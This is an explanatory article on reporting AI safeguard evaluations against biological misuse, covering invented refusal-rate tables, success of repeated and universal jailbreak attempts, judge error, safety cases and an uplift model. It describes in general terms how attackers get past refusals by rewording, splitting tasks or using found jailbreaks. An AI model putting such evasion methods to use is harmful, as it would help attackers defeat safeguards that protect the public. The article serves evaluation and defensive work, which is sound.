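Every test result describes one system under one testing procedure. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, makes this the starting point for a working group on evaluating AI in biology. The system includes the model, its system prompt, tools and safeguards, and the procedure includes the tasks, the scoring and the testers' resources. A report that a model "refuses 98.5% of harmful requests" leaves out nearly all of this information, which a developer could supply in about a page.

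### An invented report

This example uses invented figures for an imaginary model that refuses 985 of 1,000 harmful requests on the first attempt. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Line of the report | Invented entry | Mistaken reading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Source and mix of requests | 900 plain requests from subject experts and 100 disguised ones from real misuse. The model refused 99.9% of the plain requests and 86% of the disguised ones. | Disguised requests fail 98.5% of the time. |
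| Judge | A language model that misses 10% of harmful answers (5% to 20%) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Experts read every flagged answer. | The testers found every failure. |
| Success by number of attempts | 1.5% of requests after 1 attempt (0.9% to 2.5%), 6.0% after 10 (4.7% to 7.6%) and 15.0% after 100 (12.9% to 17.3%). | People who keep trying fail 98.5% of the time. |
| Severity | Of 300 catastrophic requests, none succeeded after 1 attempt (0% to 1.3%) and 6 after 100 (0.9% to 4.3%). | The average applies to the gravest requests. |
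| Best single attack | Worked on 20 of 100 further catastrophic requests (13% to 29%). | No technique does much better than the average. |
| Search effort | Four outside specialists spent 320 hours in total. One of them found the best attack after 90 hours. | No better attack exists. |
| Harmless requests | The model refused 46 of 2,000 on the same subjects (1.7% to 3.1%). | The safeguards cost ordinary users nothing. |
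| Safeguards switched on | The chat product of October 12, 2026, with its usual system prompt and classifiers. Account bans were off, but would have closed a typical account after about 40 attempts. | The results apply to every product that uses the model. |
| Not tested | Tasks split into harmless parts, languages other than English, images, and the API. | The model is secure against these too. |

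The full results by severity show how many requests succeeded at least once. The testers sent the original wording first and then automatic rewordings.

| Tier | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (300 requests) | 0 (0%) | 1 (0.3%) | 6 (2.0%) |
| Serious (300 requests) | 3 (1.0%) | 14 (4.7%) | 36 (12.0%) |
| Minor (400 requests) | 12 (3.0%) | 45 (11.3%) | 108 (27.0%) |

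A reader who worries about catastrophic misuse now has several figures for the same model. The 0% applies to someone who asks once, the 2.0% to someone who runs a simple program to reword the request 100 times, and the 20% to someone who has obtained the specialists' technique. The headline's 1.5% happens to be near the 2.0% but is far below the 20%.

Readers can use the judge's error rate to correct the count of failures. If there were actually 17 failures, a judge that misses 10% of harmful answers would find about 15.

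The developer measured the best attack again on new requests to remove the effect of luck. A search tries many techniques, and the one that does best has usually been a little lucky on the requests that the searchers used to choose it.

The note about bans helps readers interpret the 100-attempt column, because an attacker would need about three accounts to make 100 attempts.

### What system cards report now

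Anthropic's reporting on prompt injection comes closest to this example. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success by the setting the model works in, the number of attempts, and whether additional safeguards were on.

Attack success rates are much less useful when their unit isn't stated. Digital Applied (2026), a digital consultancy, quoted a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injection in coding from the Claude Fable 5 card, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. As quoted, 0.41% could be the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. If it is the share of attempts, and the attempts were independent, up to 56% of scenarios could have had at least one successful attack.

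Refusal rates for harmful requests rarely come with this much detail. Anthropic's 94.67% and 99.53% for Fable 5.1 are single-turn results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, and in the same sentence names the subject and an earlier model for comparison, but not the number of requests, the number of attempts or the judge's error rate. OpenAI also treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively, so the same model may refuse more often for one user than for another. A report should state what kind of account the testers used.

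Developers report some of the other lines more often. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious cyber requests in its coding product much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows why the safeguards line matters. Anthropic addressed some child-safety problems largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and planned to address them in training for later models. Customers who used the API with their own system prompts presumably didn't get that fix.

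The report should also include the test date, because SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores can change from one day to the next.

Reports that headline a refusal rate seem most often to omit the judge's error rate, the attack success rate after repeated attempts, and the best attack and the effort it took. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds that current evaluations focus largely on the model and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks by category of biological risk, along with refusals of harmless requests. It also recommends reporting how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how well the model performs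 once they have, and whether the safeguards are adequate in each major version of the product.

### From test results to a claim about risk

Even a complete report doesn't tell readers whether the results are good enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards on his blog, complains that the numbers rose in Anthropic's biological capability tests and the company decided they hadn't crossed its threshold, but readers couldn't tell what number would have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the same problem for safeguards. Developers need to know what to measure and what result to require for a given level of risk.

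The institute had already proposed a procedure in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and preferably which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties collecting or assessing some of it.
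4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

A refusal rate belongs in step 3, alongside other evidence such as human red-teaming and automated attacks. It is an example of what the institute calls a static evaluation on an existing dataset. It can't complete step 5 on its own because it doesn't measure how well the attacker from step 1 would do.

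The written justification in step 5 is called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. It first defines the attacker as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many each red-team member obtains and how long it takes.

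The red team is allowed to rephrase requests, split them into parts, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on the black market, so the test covers many tactics that an ordinary refusal test leaves out. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an unprotected model's answer. Testers keep their accounts but learn when the service would have banned them. For each ban, the developer adds the time it would take to replace the account, as measured by a separate team.

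The developer puts the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds:

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, D is the average damage from a success, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone willing to spend time t. The average covers all attackers, some of whom give up much sooner than others. Safeguards reduce the harm by making attackers spend more time. If an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time needed to evade them. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm without any assistant.

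An invented example shows why the refusal rate can't replace E(r). Suppose 20 people a year attempt some attack, and each needs 50 answers from the model, one a day. Those who get all 50 have a 10% chance of success, and those who give up earlier have no chance. The model refuses 98.5% of requests, and each request takes five minutes.

If every attempt has the same independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 67 attempts per answer on average. Getting all 50 answers then takes about 278 hours, or 35 eight-hour days of added work. But if the attacker can find a universal jailbreak in seven hours and use it for every request, getting all 50 takes about 11 hours, which adds less than two days.

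| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 365 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 98.5% refusals, attacker retries each request | 85 | 15% | 0.30 |
| 98.5% refusals, attacker finds a universal jailbreak | 52 | 39% | 0.78 |

The uplift is 0.20 successful attacks a year if the attacker has to retry and 0.68 if they find the jailbreak. A developer with a limit of 0.30 could release the model in the first case but not the second, although the refusal rate is the same.

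In a safety case, the developer must also state and defend the unstated assumptions behind a refusal rate. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer must argue that the requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the red team is more skilled than the novices it represents. The developer also promises to keep testing after release and to correct any rise in risk within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk above the limit, so a month was fast enough. That margin depends on the example's parameters and would disappear if an attacker could do the damage in a few days.

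Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody knows how many people attempt a biological attack each year or how long they persist, and the estimates depend heavily on expert guesses. The method is also hard to apply when a few answers from an AI are enough to cause great harm, and a safety case about novice attackers offers no assurance about a well-funded group. The method's main advantage is that critics can see which guess they disagree with and recalculate the result.

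Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already uses parts of this approach. It sets out its argument about one kind of misalignment as eight numbered claims, followed by a section on limitations. A developer could argue for its misuse safeguards in the same form.

### Objections to fuller reporting

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the text of a working jailbreak, but not the number of attempts or the judge's error rate. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological evaluations divides information into three tiers. The public gets the general method, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted experts also get detailed methods and threat models. Only those who need to know, such as the developer and relevant government agencies, get specific vulnerabilities, at least until a fix is ready or a set time has passed. The Forum suggests that developers might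 even publish the hours they spent drawing out a model's abilities.

In the invented report, the developer could publish every line and put the best attack in a confidential annex. Deciding whether to publish the 20% success rate is harder, because attackers would learn from it that searching for an attack is worthwhile. The developer could withhold the rate until a fix is ready and then publish it with the date.

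Readers can't check an unpublished annex, so an outside tester should confirm that it supports the public figures. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends giving outside testers only the access they need, for a limited time, under security rules shared across developers.

**At current prices, cost is a weaker objection to tests with many attempts than it sounds.** Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output for Claude Fable 5.2, where a token is a short piece of text. If each attempt used 200 tokens of input and 300 of output, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 requests would cost $1,360. If the model reasoned at length and used 3,000 tokens of output per attempt, the total would be about $12,000.

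People's time may cost more. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag about 1,000 in this test, and reading them at two minutes each would take a person 33 hours. At $200 an hour, the specialists' 320-hour search would cost $64,000.

A small developer could make 100 attempts at a random 200 of the requests, which would cut the fees and the reading by four fifths. If 15% of those requests succeeded, the interval would be about 10.7% to 20.6% instead of 12.9% to 17.3%, which is still precise enough to show that 1.5% is badly misleading. Short adaptive tests can also be informative. The research group AI4I (2026) found that when its automated attacker succeeded by rewriting refused requests, it usually needed only one or two rewrites. Skilled people may still find attacks that take much longer, so a short automated test can't replace the specialists.

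Reporting more figures gives marketers more to choose from. The hypothetical developer could advertise that its model "refused 100% of catastrophic requests", which is true for one attempt. A developer can guard against this by announcing the headline figure before the test and using the same table for each model, so that readers notice if a row disappears.

It also helps to state a claim's limits in the same sentence as the number. When Anthropic announced that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, the one-sentence summary in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) limited the figure to that technique. The result would have been much easier to misquote if the summary had said only "99% effective".

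Buyers choosing among ten models can't study ten long reports, so they want one score. An average such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index is convenient, but for judging security, a headline result from the most harmful tier of requests would be more useful: "After 320 hours of searching, the best attack worked on 20% of catastrophic requests."

This headline has a serious flaw if developers run their own searches, because a developer that stopped after ten hours would probably find a weaker attack and get a better score than one that tested more carefully. To avoid this, an outside tester would have to examine every model with the same skills and budget. FAR.AI and Gray Swan already run the same tests on different developers' models, though neither measures exactly this. GovAI sketches another option, composite "safeguard levels" that indicate whether a product is adequately protected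 against different kinds of attacker. Buyers could then check a single level, while specialists could read the results behind it.

### Questions to ask of a published refusal rate

- What kinds of request did the testers send, how many of each, and how did the model do on each kind?
- Who or what judged the answers, and how often is that judge wrong?
- How many attempts did each request get, and could the attacker learn from refusals?
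- Could the attacker split a task into harmless parts or use a second model?
- What happened on the gravest requests alone?
- What was the best attack anyone found, and how much skilled time went into the search?
- Which product, account type and safeguards did the testers use, and on what date?
- How many harmless requests did the same system refuse?
- What result would have made the developer delay or restrict the release?
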